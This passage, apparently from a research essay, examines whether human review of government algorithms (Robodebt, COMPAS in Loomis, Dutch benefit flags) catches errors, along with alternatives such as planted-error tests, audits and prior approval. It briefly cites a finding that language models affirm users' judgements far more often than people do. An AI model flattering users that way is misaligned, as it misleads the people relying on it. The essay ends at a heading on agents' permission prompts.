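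Averaging gives the wrong result for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would calculate A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits, although the person had correctly reported earning nothing. Checking a payslip or calling the employer would have revealed the error.

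The scheme had no ordinary override rate because, in its early form, an officer did not normally examine a case before the software raised the debt. The nearest equivalent is how often recipients corrected the record. The government acknowledged in early 2017 that about a fifth of those who received letters had explained the discrepancy and owed nothing. That figure depends on people who understood the letter, still had their payslips and managed to use the online system, so it is a poor guide to how many of those who gave up or never received the letter also owed nothing.

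Ministers could not say that an official had reviewed each debt, so they defended the scheme by saying that the first letter was only a request for information and that recipients had the opportunity to correct it. This gave the reviewer's job to the recipients, who had the most to lose and no power to demand records from an employer.

The scale of the scheme depended on removing the officers. The department had previously investigated around 20,000 discrepancies a year, but under the scheme it was at one point sending about that many letters a week. Even at two hours per case, reviewing that many would have required more than 1,000 full-time staff. Keeping officers involved would have slowed the scheme and so limited the number of people harmed before somebody stopped it.

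In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A later judgment found that the government had wrongly asserted at least A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. It found that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm.

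The commission also found that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that the proposed averaging was not lawful. Ministers and senior officials allowed the scheme to start and continue. A clerk's review at the end of the process would not have made averaging lawful. Michigan's investigators had followed a similar practice and confirmed false fraud findings. The Australian scheme needed officers to obtain evidence about when people had worked, because a clerk who only approved the software's calculation would have left the debts unchanged.

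### Would better review have helped?

Review failed in Poland even though it had a reasonable chance of working, since the clerks met the people concerned and could legally change the result. The government could have made changes easier and stopped managers from forbidding them, and some people would probably have received better help. The Polish case supports Green's claim that formal authority to override software achieves little on its own. So few clerks openly tried to change results that the case does not show that clerks with real freedom would have chosen badly. Even with that freedom, they could not have repaired the formula or changed the rule that gave Profile III so little.

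The Dutch officials had no real way to review the model's flags usefully. They did not know why a case had been flagged, and the repayment rule turned small mistakes into very large debts. More training or time would not have fixed either problem. The tax administration needed to remove nationality from the model before using it, and parliament or the courts needed to change the repayment rule.

Robodebt is evidence against abandoning human checks, since officers' investigations had previously caught the kind of error that averaging produced. Green does not propose abandoning them either, but argues that agencies should first justify using the software at all. In Robodebt's case, legal advice against averaging was available before the scheme began.

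The evidence does not yet show whether human review worked in Austria or at the Home Office. The AMS designed a promising process but never tested it at full scale, and the results of the Home Office's process remain largely unknown. Both agencies could still point out that an official made the final decision when somebody challenged the software, and in Austria that argument eventually succeeded.

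## Does a human signature make flawed decisions accepted, and who takes the blame?

Green argues that human oversight legitimises flawed software, starting from a reasonable worry. Governments should hesitate to use software that makes mistakes, but human review seems to remove that reason to hesitate. If reviewers miss the mistakes, the software is as bad as before, but people have stopped worrying about it. When it harms someone, the official who approved the decision is the obvious person to blame, although agency leaders chose the software and a vendor built it.

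Green treats a call for frequent overrides as a bad sign. If officials often have to override a tool because it is inaccurate or leaves out something essential, Green says the agency should fix the problem or stop using the tool. This advice is too strict for tools that only do part of a job. The Colorado child-welfare score left out new allegations and still seems to have helped social workers protect children. The advice suits Poland's flawed profiling formula much better.

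"Legitimation" could mean that the public accepts a system more readily, that courts uphold it, that agencies adopt software they would otherwise have rejected, or that blame moves to front-line staff. Each of these needs separate evidence, because a court could approve a tool that the public opposes.

### Public opinion

In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) asked Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, to rate short descriptions of government decisions, from which potholes to fix to which prisoners to release on parole. Each person rated 30 descriptions on a scale from −100 to 100, by how strongly they agreed that the decision was legitimate. One group of 294 people rated decisions made by a computer program that got between 10% and 50% of cases wrong. In these descriptions, the organisation hired a professional to oversee the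 decision, notified citizens that a program was deciding, or did neither. Another 305 people rated similar decisions made by humans.

The program's decisions were rated 8.9 on average with an overseer, −3.9 with only a notice and −26.4 with neither. Every ten percentage points of error lowered the rating by about 11 points, so adding an overseer where there had been neither raised it at least as much as cutting the error rate from 40% to 10%. Compared with a notice, the overseer added 19 points for parole and 17 for policing but made no significant difference for potholes. Waldman and Martin had predicted that oversight would add less as decisions became more important.

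The descriptions did not explain what the overseer did, so respondents may have assumed that this person would correct the errors they had just read about. That would be a sensible reason for a higher rating. It would also be a good example of the false sense of security Green describes, because Dell'Acqua's recruiters and most of the 62 bail judges corrected their software badly.

The overseen program even scored higher than human decision-makers, who averaged −8.7. Part of that gap comes from the study's design. Half the descriptions were meant to involve data about people's online browsing, and respondents objected much more when a human used that data.

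*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 1,919 American job seekers imagined being evaluated by hiring systems. They saw eight pairs of systems and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants were wrongly rejected, and what recourse applicants had. Having a human make the final decision raised the chance that people chose a system by 27 percentage points. Reducing wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points, which is not significantly different.

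Job seekers cared surprisingly little about which applications the human saw. In some systems, the AI only made suggestions and a person decided on every applicant. In others, the AI screened applicants and the person chose among those who passed, so nobody could reverse the AI's rejection of a qualified applicant. Compared with AI alone, a person who saw every applicant added 28.7 points, and a person who saw only those who passed added 25.7. The difference did not grow when wrongful rejections were more common.

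People may have good reasons besides accuracy to want a human to decide, such as the respect it shows them. But they would need to know that the human was really deciding. An employer could say "a human decides" when a manager approves the AI's shortlist in under a minute, and applicants would have no way to tell.

Human oversight does not always improve people's opinions. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 267 people considered loan applications. They found the procedure fairer when applicants could contest the decision, but human oversight had no detectable effect, though an experiment of that size could miss a modest one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the human's role also matters, because the loan study added a supervisor while theirs specified who made the decision. That can't be the whole explanation, since Waldman and Martin's overseer was also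 only a supervisor.

The type of decision also matters. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes an American experiment in which people judged algorithms and humans similarly for tasks such as scheduling work but considered algorithms less fair for hiring. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that machine-based decisions got the lowest fairness scores in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Part of the difference came from how accurate people thought the decisions were. Other safeguards seem to reassure people less. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), a study of businesses, found that notices and impact statements did not generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate.

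There is fairly good evidence that people often accept software more when they hear that a human has a role, even when they know how often the software is wrong. But this evidence comes from survey answers, and research on perceived fairness has come almost entirely from Western democracies. What people do can also differ from what they accept. Job seekers in Wang's study rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. Benefit claimants can't take their claim to another government, so they may comply with a system they consider illegitimate.

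### What the court decided in *Loomis*

Judges write down their reasons, so it is easier to see how much a human role matters to them. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report in which COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that these scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation, and imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

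Loomis argued on appeal that COMPAS had denied him an individual sentence because it compares defendants with groups of other offenders. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that this could violate due process if the score determined the sentence. But Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases, and the Court expected judges to use their discretion too. The Court's answer therefore depended on the judge's discretion.

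The Court also restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider it when deciding whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the deciding factor. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. They must also receive written warnings, for example that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that researchers in some studies had asked whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

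The Court upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the trial judge had given the score "little or no weight". The judge had said after the sentencing that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

Green thinks the Court contradicted itself. It praised risk scores for giving judges better information, but warned that the information might be wrong or biased. Although it wanted scores to improve sentencing, it approved the use of this one because it had not changed the sentence. Green argues that if the Court did not trust COMPAS, it should have kept the scores away from judges until the scores improved, and that if it did not think an algorithm should alter a sentence, it should have kept algorithms out of sentencing.

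The Court has a good defence. Its finding that the sentence would have been the same concerned only whether Loomis should be resentenced, and did not bar scores from ever changing a decision. The Court expressly allowed judges to use COMPAS when setting drug tests, electronic monitoring and other conditions of supervision. A doctor who orders a second test often gives the treatment already planned, but the test is still worthwhile because its result sometimes points to a different one. Loomis's lawyer conceded that the defence would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

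The Court also had to consider how judges would decide without scores. It worried that they often relied on intuition, and more information, with warnings attached, might be an improvement. Courts routinely treat witnesses as useful but fallible, so it is not contradictory to tell a judge the same about scores.

This defence works well for conditions of supervision but much less well for prison sentences. The Court allowed judges to use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, but prohibited them from using it to decide whether to imprison someone. It is hard to see how a judge could do the first without doing the second. In Loomis's case, the judge cited the score as a reason for ruling out probation, which comes close to the prohibited use.

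The Court then relied on the judge's own account of what would have happened without the score. Judges may be sincere and still be wrong, because people often don't notice how advice has affected them. Judges in Virginia rejected most recommendations for diversion, but the recommendations still shortened sentences on average. An appeal court that asks each judge whether the score mattered will rarely detect such an effect.

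Two justices agreed with the result but were uneasy about the reasoning. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that is clear in principle but difficult to check. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She pointed out that the Supreme Court of Wisconsin itself did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked but got few answers, and they had refused a brief from its developer, over Abrahamson's dissent.

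*Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a notice about the ruling from COMPAS's developer, equivant, has the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The notice quotes the condition that judges must observe the Court's limitations. But the company was still able to advertise its score with a judgment that upheld a sentence because the score had not affected it.

*Loomis* is strong evidence that a court can uphold the use of a risk score partly because a human makes the final decision, but it does not show that courts generally do so. In SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice did not treat the lender's formal decision as sufficient human involvement by itself. Austria's highest administrative court took the same approach to the employment service's advisers, although a lower court later found their role substantial enough.

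### Would agencies have used the software anyway?

There is much less evidence that human review leads agencies to adopt software they would otherwise have rejected. Most of it comes from agencies defending tools they had already chosen, such as Austria's description of its tool as a "second opinion" and Homeland Security's reasons for exempting its own from safeguards. These statements show that officials find human review useful as a defense, but not that the agencies would have given up the tools without it.

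Experiments with individuals make the claim plausible. Wang and colleagues cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecast much. They also cite Sele and Chugunova, who found that putting a human in the loop increased the uptake of automated decisions and made them less accurate. But a minister buying software for a whole agency must consider budgets, staff and the law, and may care less about feeling in control.

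Governments have also automated decisions without human review, as Australia did with Robodebt and the Netherlands did with speeding fines. If agencies will automate regardless, a mandate may only change how they do it.

To show causation, researchers could compare similar agencies before and after some of them come under a law that permits a kind of software only with human review. The law would have to replace a ban, because if agencies could already use the software freely, the new requirement might discourage its use. Researchers could also ask legislators or senior officials whether they would approve a proposed risk score. Participants would be randomly assigned to see the proposal alone, with a human reviewer added, or with better evidence of accuracy instead. Comparing approval rates would show whether the reviewer or the evidence persuades them more.

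One reason to find this out early is Koulu's point that once legislators have written human oversight into procedural rights and duties, it becomes harder to question whether oversight works at all.

### The moral crumple zone

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because they relied on a control room light that showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. They reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission found that the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it also blamed poor training, unclear procedures and control room design.

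Madeleine Clare Elish uses this accident to explain the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology, even if the operator had little control over it. An official who approves a wrong risk score is in a similar position to an operator watching a misleading light.

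Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, warn that blaming the operator can allow a faulty system to stay in use. They divide failures into those of the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. An agency that stops investigating once it knows who signed has considered only the human. They also argue that a trade-off is unavoidable. If a person and the software pass a case back and forth several times, the result is easier to explain, but it is harder to say who is responsible for it. A single signature at the end makes responsibility look simple but reveals little about what the software did.

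In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to the suspect. Representatives of the three companies behind the technology blamed the officers' investigation. So did the police chief, who told the television programme *60 Minutes* that the work had been sloppy and that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

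The chief had a point, because by the chief's own admission the system was wrong 96% of the time, and a detective should have treated any match as probably false. But that error rate also counts against the chief. If a department keeps using software that produces 24 wrong names for every right one, a detective will eventually believe a wrong name. Green adds that the department's leaders had chosen, despite opposition, a technology known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents. The officers who handled the case were disciplined, but the leaders who had chosen the technology were not.

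In 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 to settle his lawsuit and agreed that police would no longer arrest people based solely on a facial recognition match.

### Agency laundering

Leaders can also avoid responsibility without anyone punishing the reviewer. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject but fears angering the colleagues who teach it. The head appoints a committee of people who already want to abolish the subject, then tells those colleagues that the committee decided.

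They call this agency laundering, by analogy with mixing illegal cash into the takings of an honest business. People launder their agency when they are morally responsible for a result but give another person or process a part in causing it, and present that person or process as neutral, reliable or otherwise trustworthy. This hides how much they caused the result themselves, so they fail to account for it. On this view, being responsible for an action means owing others an explanation of one's reasons. The department head's colleagues can ask why there was a committee, but they don't know to ask why the head wanted the subject gone.

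Most of Rubel and colleagues' examples are about people who hide behind technology, but their definition also covers people who hide behind other people. Suppose the head of a welfare office buys fraud software to cut spending and gives clerks one minute to review each accusation. When a claimant complains about a false accusation, the head replies that an experienced official made the decision. The claimant can ask the clerk why they approved the accusation, but may never learn that they should be asking the head about the one-minute limit.

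Leaders can delegate a decision without laundering it. If the department head had appointed the committee out of a real commitment to democratic government, the head would owe colleagues an explanation only of the decision to delegate. An agency head who gives reviewers enough time and publicly explains why the agency uses the software is not laundering decisions, even if a reviewer later makes a mistake. To tell whether leaders laundered a decision, an investigator would need to know what they knew about the software and the reviewers' working conditions.

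### Do people blame the human or the machine?

In Waldman and Martin's survey, each extra ten percentage points of error lowered the perceived legitimacy of human decision-makers by about 15 points, compared with 11 for a program. Respondents were therefore less forgiving of human error, but this is only indirect evidence about whom they would blame, because they were asked only about the decision.

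*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, a 2020 paper by Edmond Awad and colleagues, comes closer. They asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less. The second case resembles a reviewer failing to correct a software mistake, and the finding supports Elish's idea.

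Following the software can also protect people from blame. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard care, they were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice did not similarly protect the doctor. This fits Albright's explanation of Kentucky bail judges' behaviour.

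The Detroit detective also followed the software but got no such protection, perhaps because Kentucky's law recommended release, so judges could point to it, whereas a facial recognition match is supposed to be only a lead. If so, a mandate that insists on the human's final responsibility makes it riskier for officials to follow the software but no safer to override it.

Blame plausibly moves to front-line staff, but the evidence consists of a few striking cases and some experiments about drivers and doctors. Leaders are sometimes blamed too. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, although officials had reviewed the flagged claims. A better test would compare many failures of public software, with and without a human reviewer, and record whom the agencies disciplined, whom the courts held liable and whether the software stayed in use.

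### Someone to challenge

A defender of human oversight could accept much of this and still want a named official on every decision. A claimant can ask an official for reasons, complain to their superior or question them in court, but can't argue with a formula. Robodebt's victims might have been better off if they could have phoned someone who had looked at their file.

But an official's name is of little use to the person affected if the official can't explain or change the decision. Loomis could dispute the judge's view of the crime, but nobody in court could explain how COMPAS weighed its factors. The Dutch officials who checked childcare claims could not have told parents why their scores were high. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a nominal human in the loop gives job applicants nothing to invoke.

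A right of appeal makes people more willing to accept a decision system. Job seekers in one study were 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human would re-examine a rejection on request. They valued this at least as much when a human had already been involved in the decision, so people apparently don't regard human involvement and appeal as substitutes. In a loan experiment, the ability to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but human oversight did not. A government could provide an appeal without requiring an official to sign every decision first, as the Dutch do with speeding fines.

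Appeals help only the people who file them. In Michigan, most of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed turned out to be wrong. Reviewers who look at every case before the decision takes effect could help people who would never appeal, but only if they find the errors. If a reviewer just signs, the claimant can name a person in the appeal but must still show that the software was wrong.

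## Can human review be repaired, or should another safeguard replace it?

In 2017 Michigan settled a lawsuit over its fraud software by promising to involve a person in every fraud determination, according to Crootof and colleagues. The promise was worth having, but if the new reviewers averaged claimants' wages as the old ones had, they would confirm many of the same false accusations. To do much better, a state has to change what reviewers know, how they work, or how it chooses the software.

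### Saying what the person is for

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify what a human reviewer is for. The reviewer might be there to correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons, treat people with dignity, or answer for the result. The role could also be to show that somebody has done something about the risks, slow the process down, preserve a job, or help the public use the system.

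These jobs need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions must understand them but doesn't need to be able to change them, and someone who is there to take the blame needs no power. A self-driving truck might have a driver because people handle emergencies better, because a union wanted to save the job, or because the manufacturer wants somebody else to be liable. Only the first reason requires evidence about how drivers perform in emergencies.

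Few companies will admit that a driver is there to absorb liability. Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter regulation for companies that describe the job and can defend the description, and fines or a presumption of bad faith for those that refuse or mislead. Defining a reviewer's job in law doesn't make the reviewer better at it, so this cannot repair review on its own. But it takes very little effort and lets auditors know what to measure. If Polish law had said that job centre clerks were there to correct wrong profiles, the ministry would have struggled to explain why they changed fewer than one in 100.

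### Four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argues that a reviewer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. Reviewers need causal power, meaning that their actions can make a relevant difference. They need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. They need the self-control to choose an action and carry it out, which a bored or exhausted person may fail to do. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

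The conditions help explain some of the failures. Polish clerks whose managers banned changes lacked causal power, and the Dutch officials who checked childcare claims lacked epistemic access because they did not know why the model had flagged a family. Causal power also comes in degrees. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of route-planning software, which might let a driver only accept or reject one route, choose from several, or take part in the planning from the start. They expect the last arrangement to have the most potential for safety.

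Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. An official who could not have known about an error, or could not have changed it, is therefore not responsible for letting it through, even if they signed the file. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those with one.

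The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the paper on twelve mistaken assumptions, adopts the four conditions but requires employers to help operators meet them by providing stable contracts, fair pay, enough time and the freedom to override without fear of punishment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, adds that stimulating work and some autonomy should help with self-control.

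The conditions can help an agency spot a hopeless process, but they are a poor way to certify a promising one because the agency may not know whether it has met them. The 62 bail judges could override the software, had information it lacked and presumably meant well, yet most of them did worse than the software. Many misjudged which facts predicted misconduct, so they arguably lacked epistemic access. But an agency can find out whether its reviewers know enough only by measuring their results.

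### Judging before seeing the score

A judge who sees a high risk score tends to notice the evidence that fits it, as Sterz and colleagues explain. The court could hide the score until the judge has recorded a provisional decision. Green considers this promising and cites an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which 199 people received AI advice on healthier ingredients for meals. People followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were simply shown it with an explanation. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most.

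A smaller study that Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues published in 2022 is less encouraging. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. When they had to record provisional findings before seeing its output, they agreed with the tool less often, whether or not it was right, and were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with it.

Having reviewers judge each case before they see the software's score seems to make them more independent, but not necessarily better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. It should help most where reviewers have information that the software lacks, and it could add errors where the software is much more accurate than they are. It is also slow, because officials have to read every file properly first. An agency could instead hide the score in a random tenth of cases and compare those decisions with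 the rest to learn how often officials would have agreed with the software anyway.

### Planting errors

Airports have measured how well their baggage screeners detect threats for decades. A program called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then gets a message that they caught or missed the fictional threat, and the airport learns how often each screener succeeds without needing real threats to measure it.

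Such tests are especially useful when real errors are rare. In an experiment Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered, baggage-like images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Newly trained airport screeners later showed the same tendency. Wolfe's group also found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. Planted errors might therefore improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it. Sterz and colleagues likewise cite research in which people learned to recognise a system's errors by encountering them in training.

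A welfare office could test an official with 200 old files whose correct outcomes it has established. It would attach wrong recommendations to half of them and right ones to the rest, mix the files into the official's work over several months, and remove them before anyone received a decision. Suppose the official overrides 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and six of the 100 right ones. The official is ten times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, which is just enough to reduce errors if the software is wrong in 10% of real cases. If it is wrong in only 5%, the ratio would have to exceed 19.

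An agency can plant only the errors it already understands, whereas airports know what a gun looks like. Michigan's agency thought averaging wages was correct, so it would have marked down any investigator who refused to. Good results also cover only the part of the job that the agency tests. In 2015, undercover agents from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although American airports had used projected threats for years. One agent had a fake bomb taped to their back, where a bag X-ray would not have shown it.

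### The people around the reviewer

The reviewer discussed so far works alone with the software. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professional expertise and oversight both come from working relationships. Oversight depends on relationships among the staff who use a system, between the staff and its developers, and between the staff and the people they make decisions about. Developers who study officials' workplaces understand the work better, and officials can help them correct the data. Banks worries that software will weaken these ties, because a precise score or a fluent answer makes asking a colleague seem unnecessary. A study Banks cites found that leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

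This fits what happened in Allegheny County, where hotline staff asked one another for advice, and it suggests that the radiologists' reluctance to seek a second opinion could be a drawback of judging first. But the essay is theoretical and does not measure whether closer relationships reduce errors. Colleagues can also share a mistake, as Michigan's investigators did. An agency could test the idea by having some teams discuss difficult cases every morning and comparing how many planted errors they and the other teams catch.

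Johann Laux starts from suspicion instead of cooperation and recommends "institutionalised distrust". The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because elections, courts and divided powers protect them from bad officials. Laux applies this distrust to the reviewers who influence a decision and to the auditors and appeal bodies who check it afterwards, since any of them may lack skill or have the wrong incentives. Under his six principles, agencies would justify their review arrangements with evidence, rotate auditors, use groups for some decisions, divide power among oversight bodies, let people challenge poor review, and publish how well review works.

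These principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on every two years is harder for a developer to win over but has less time to learn how the system works. Choosing the number of reviewers involves a similar trade-off. Laux thinks the AI Act's check of face matches needs three people instead of two if it is supposed to make reviewers more competent. Suppose each reviewer gets one match in five wrong, whether the match is true or false, and their mistakes are independent. If two reviewers must both confirm a match, they let through 4% of false matches but reject 36% of true ones. If three decide by majority, both figures are about 10%. Three make fewer mistakes overall, but two are better if the main worry is arresting the wrong person.

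### Justification and approval

Green would put the main safeguard before the agency starts using the algorithm. Under institutional oversight, the agency writes a public justification and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body has approved it.

The agency has to explain why an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses cross a red line because they violate fundamental rights, and no amount of accuracy can justify them. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To be trustworthy, an algorithm must make accurate and fair predictions in tests on the task at hand, and outsiders must be able to inspect its code, data and development. The standard rises with the stakes. Green combines the two considerations as follows:

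| | Low need for discretion | High need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide most or all cases, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide most or all cases, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

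When the 62 judges decided bail, the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. That looks like a pure prediction problem with little need for discretion, and the algorithm ranked defendants better than most of the judges did. If it also passed Green's tests of fairness and openness, it should decide most cases.

But somebody also has to decide how much risk justifies jailing a person whom no court has convicted, and a judge may know about a threat to a witness. If those considerations make the need for discretion high, judges should decide without the tool unless research shows that it improves their decisions. The study of these judges could not test that. Two reasonable people could therefore use the table and reach nearly opposite conclusions about the same court. They might agree more if they split the decision, with the legislature publicly setting the acceptable risk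 once and judges handling the exceptions.

An agency that has people and software share a decision also has to show that they do it well together. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, followed by laboratory tests with the officials who will do the work. After launch, the agency would monitor for problems such as racial disparities in overrides. None of the policies Green surveyed required testing people and the algorithm together before use.

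For the approval stage, Green cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's consent before using it. State and federal agencies could adapt the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and justifies the final version in light of them.

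This proposal would change more than any repair to human review, but the evidence for it is mostly past failures that it might have prevented. Robodebt is the best example, because officials would have found the early legal advice against income averaging harder to ignore if they had been required to publish a justification for the scheme.

### Cost, delay and weak participation

Suppose an agency wants to know whether software reduces its officials' error rate from 10% to 8%. It needs about 3,200 decisions with the software and 3,200 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,070 hours, or 30 weeks of work for one person. A small town might not be able to afford this, but a national welfare agency easily could. Towns that buy the same tool could share a study, although the bail trials in Wisconsin and Utah suggest that results may not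 transfer well.

Delay does harm when the software works. Colorado's child-welfare score seems to have prevented injuries, and a county that spends two years approving such a tool gives up two years of that benefit. But only trying the tool on real cases, not a laboratory test, could have revealed the benefit. An agency with a promising tool could ask for permission to run a limited randomised trial, which would shorten the delay and produce better evidence.

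Public approval is the weaker stage. Green concedes that robust participation "remains an open challenge". Few benefit claimants or defendants will comment on a draft rule, while a vendor can pay someone to do it. A majority may also approve a tool that mainly burdens a minority. Outsiders may have no power either. In 2020 Britain's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm, and that Ofqual responded to the Royal Statistical Society's offer of help by asking for non-disclosure agreements. A council that can refuse consent, as in Cambridge, is a much stronger check.

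Green objects that even perfect review would make unjust systems harder to oppose, and the objection is serious. A flawless facial recognition system could still let police identify everyone at a protest. The objection also applies to institutional oversight, because a published study and a council vote would legitimise a system far more than a clerk's signature does. That is welcome if the system deserves acceptance, but otherwise the vote makes it harder to remove. An approval that expires after a few years would at least reopen the question.

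### Doing without case-by-case review

A ban avoids this problem. Several American jurisdictions have banned or suspended police use of facial recognition and predictive policing. The EU was more cautious about bans. According to Green, 62 civil society organisations asked for red lines before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, but the proposal classified most of the uses they objected to as high-risk instead of prohibiting them.

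Bans also have drawbacks. Police who cannot use facial recognition lose one way of finding missing children, and they still have to rely on eyewitnesses, who also misidentify people. A permanent ban makes most sense when the objection would still apply if the system were perfectly accurate. If the objection is to the error rate, the agency could suspend the system until someone shows that it has improved.

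*Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) proposes removing the reviewer instead. It argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow AI advice least when it would help them most. Decision-makers who know their limits should therefore commit in advance to defer to AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he could not resist the Sirens. Dell'Acqua's recruiters would have made better decisions that way. However, probation officers who had committed to defer to OxRec would have passed along every score from the swapped formulas. Deferring is sensible only if somebody has tested the software on the task and keeps testing it.

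The law already limits discretion in similar ways. Crootof and colleagues mention tables that set compensation for a workplace injury without adjusting it to the individual. They knew of no law that keeps people out of algorithmic decisions, though one scholar had proposed such laws for cases where human involvement would add error and bias.

An agency can also automate only some of its cases. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the software decides. If it has several, a person picks one, and on some tasks this made decisions more accurate. The 95% is an average over all cases, though, so the software could be wrong more than 5% of the time in the cases it decides alone.

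An agency can check any decisions it automates after they are made. Suppose it makes 100,000 decisions a year and 5% are wrong. By spending an hour on each of 400 randomly chosen decisions, auditors can estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. That takes 400 hours, whereas having an official look at every case for one minute would take nearly 1,700 hours and might catch very few errors.

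Audits are most useful for errors with a common cause. Once auditors discover that the software averages wages, the agency can reopen every affected case, including those of people who never appealed. But a sample of 400 cases will almost certainly miss a mistake that affects one family in 10,000. That family needs to be able to appeal to someone who can gather new evidence and reverse the decision. If a decision would cause harm before the appeal is heard, such as by stopping the payments that cover a family's rent, the agency should either have someone check the facts first or keep paying until the appeal is over.

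## Do people check what AI agents ask them to approve?

A family that loses its benefits can appeal, but an appeal can't restore a year of records that an AI agent has deleted. Companies that sell agents have therefore usually required a person's approval before the agent does anything risky. This is one kind of human sign-off, meaning a person's formal approval of an agent's action or of a model's training or release.

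Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, using online services or messaging other agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through its public interface. Most of the evidence about sign-off also comes from programmers, who probably understand what they are approving better than most people would.

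### The permission prompt

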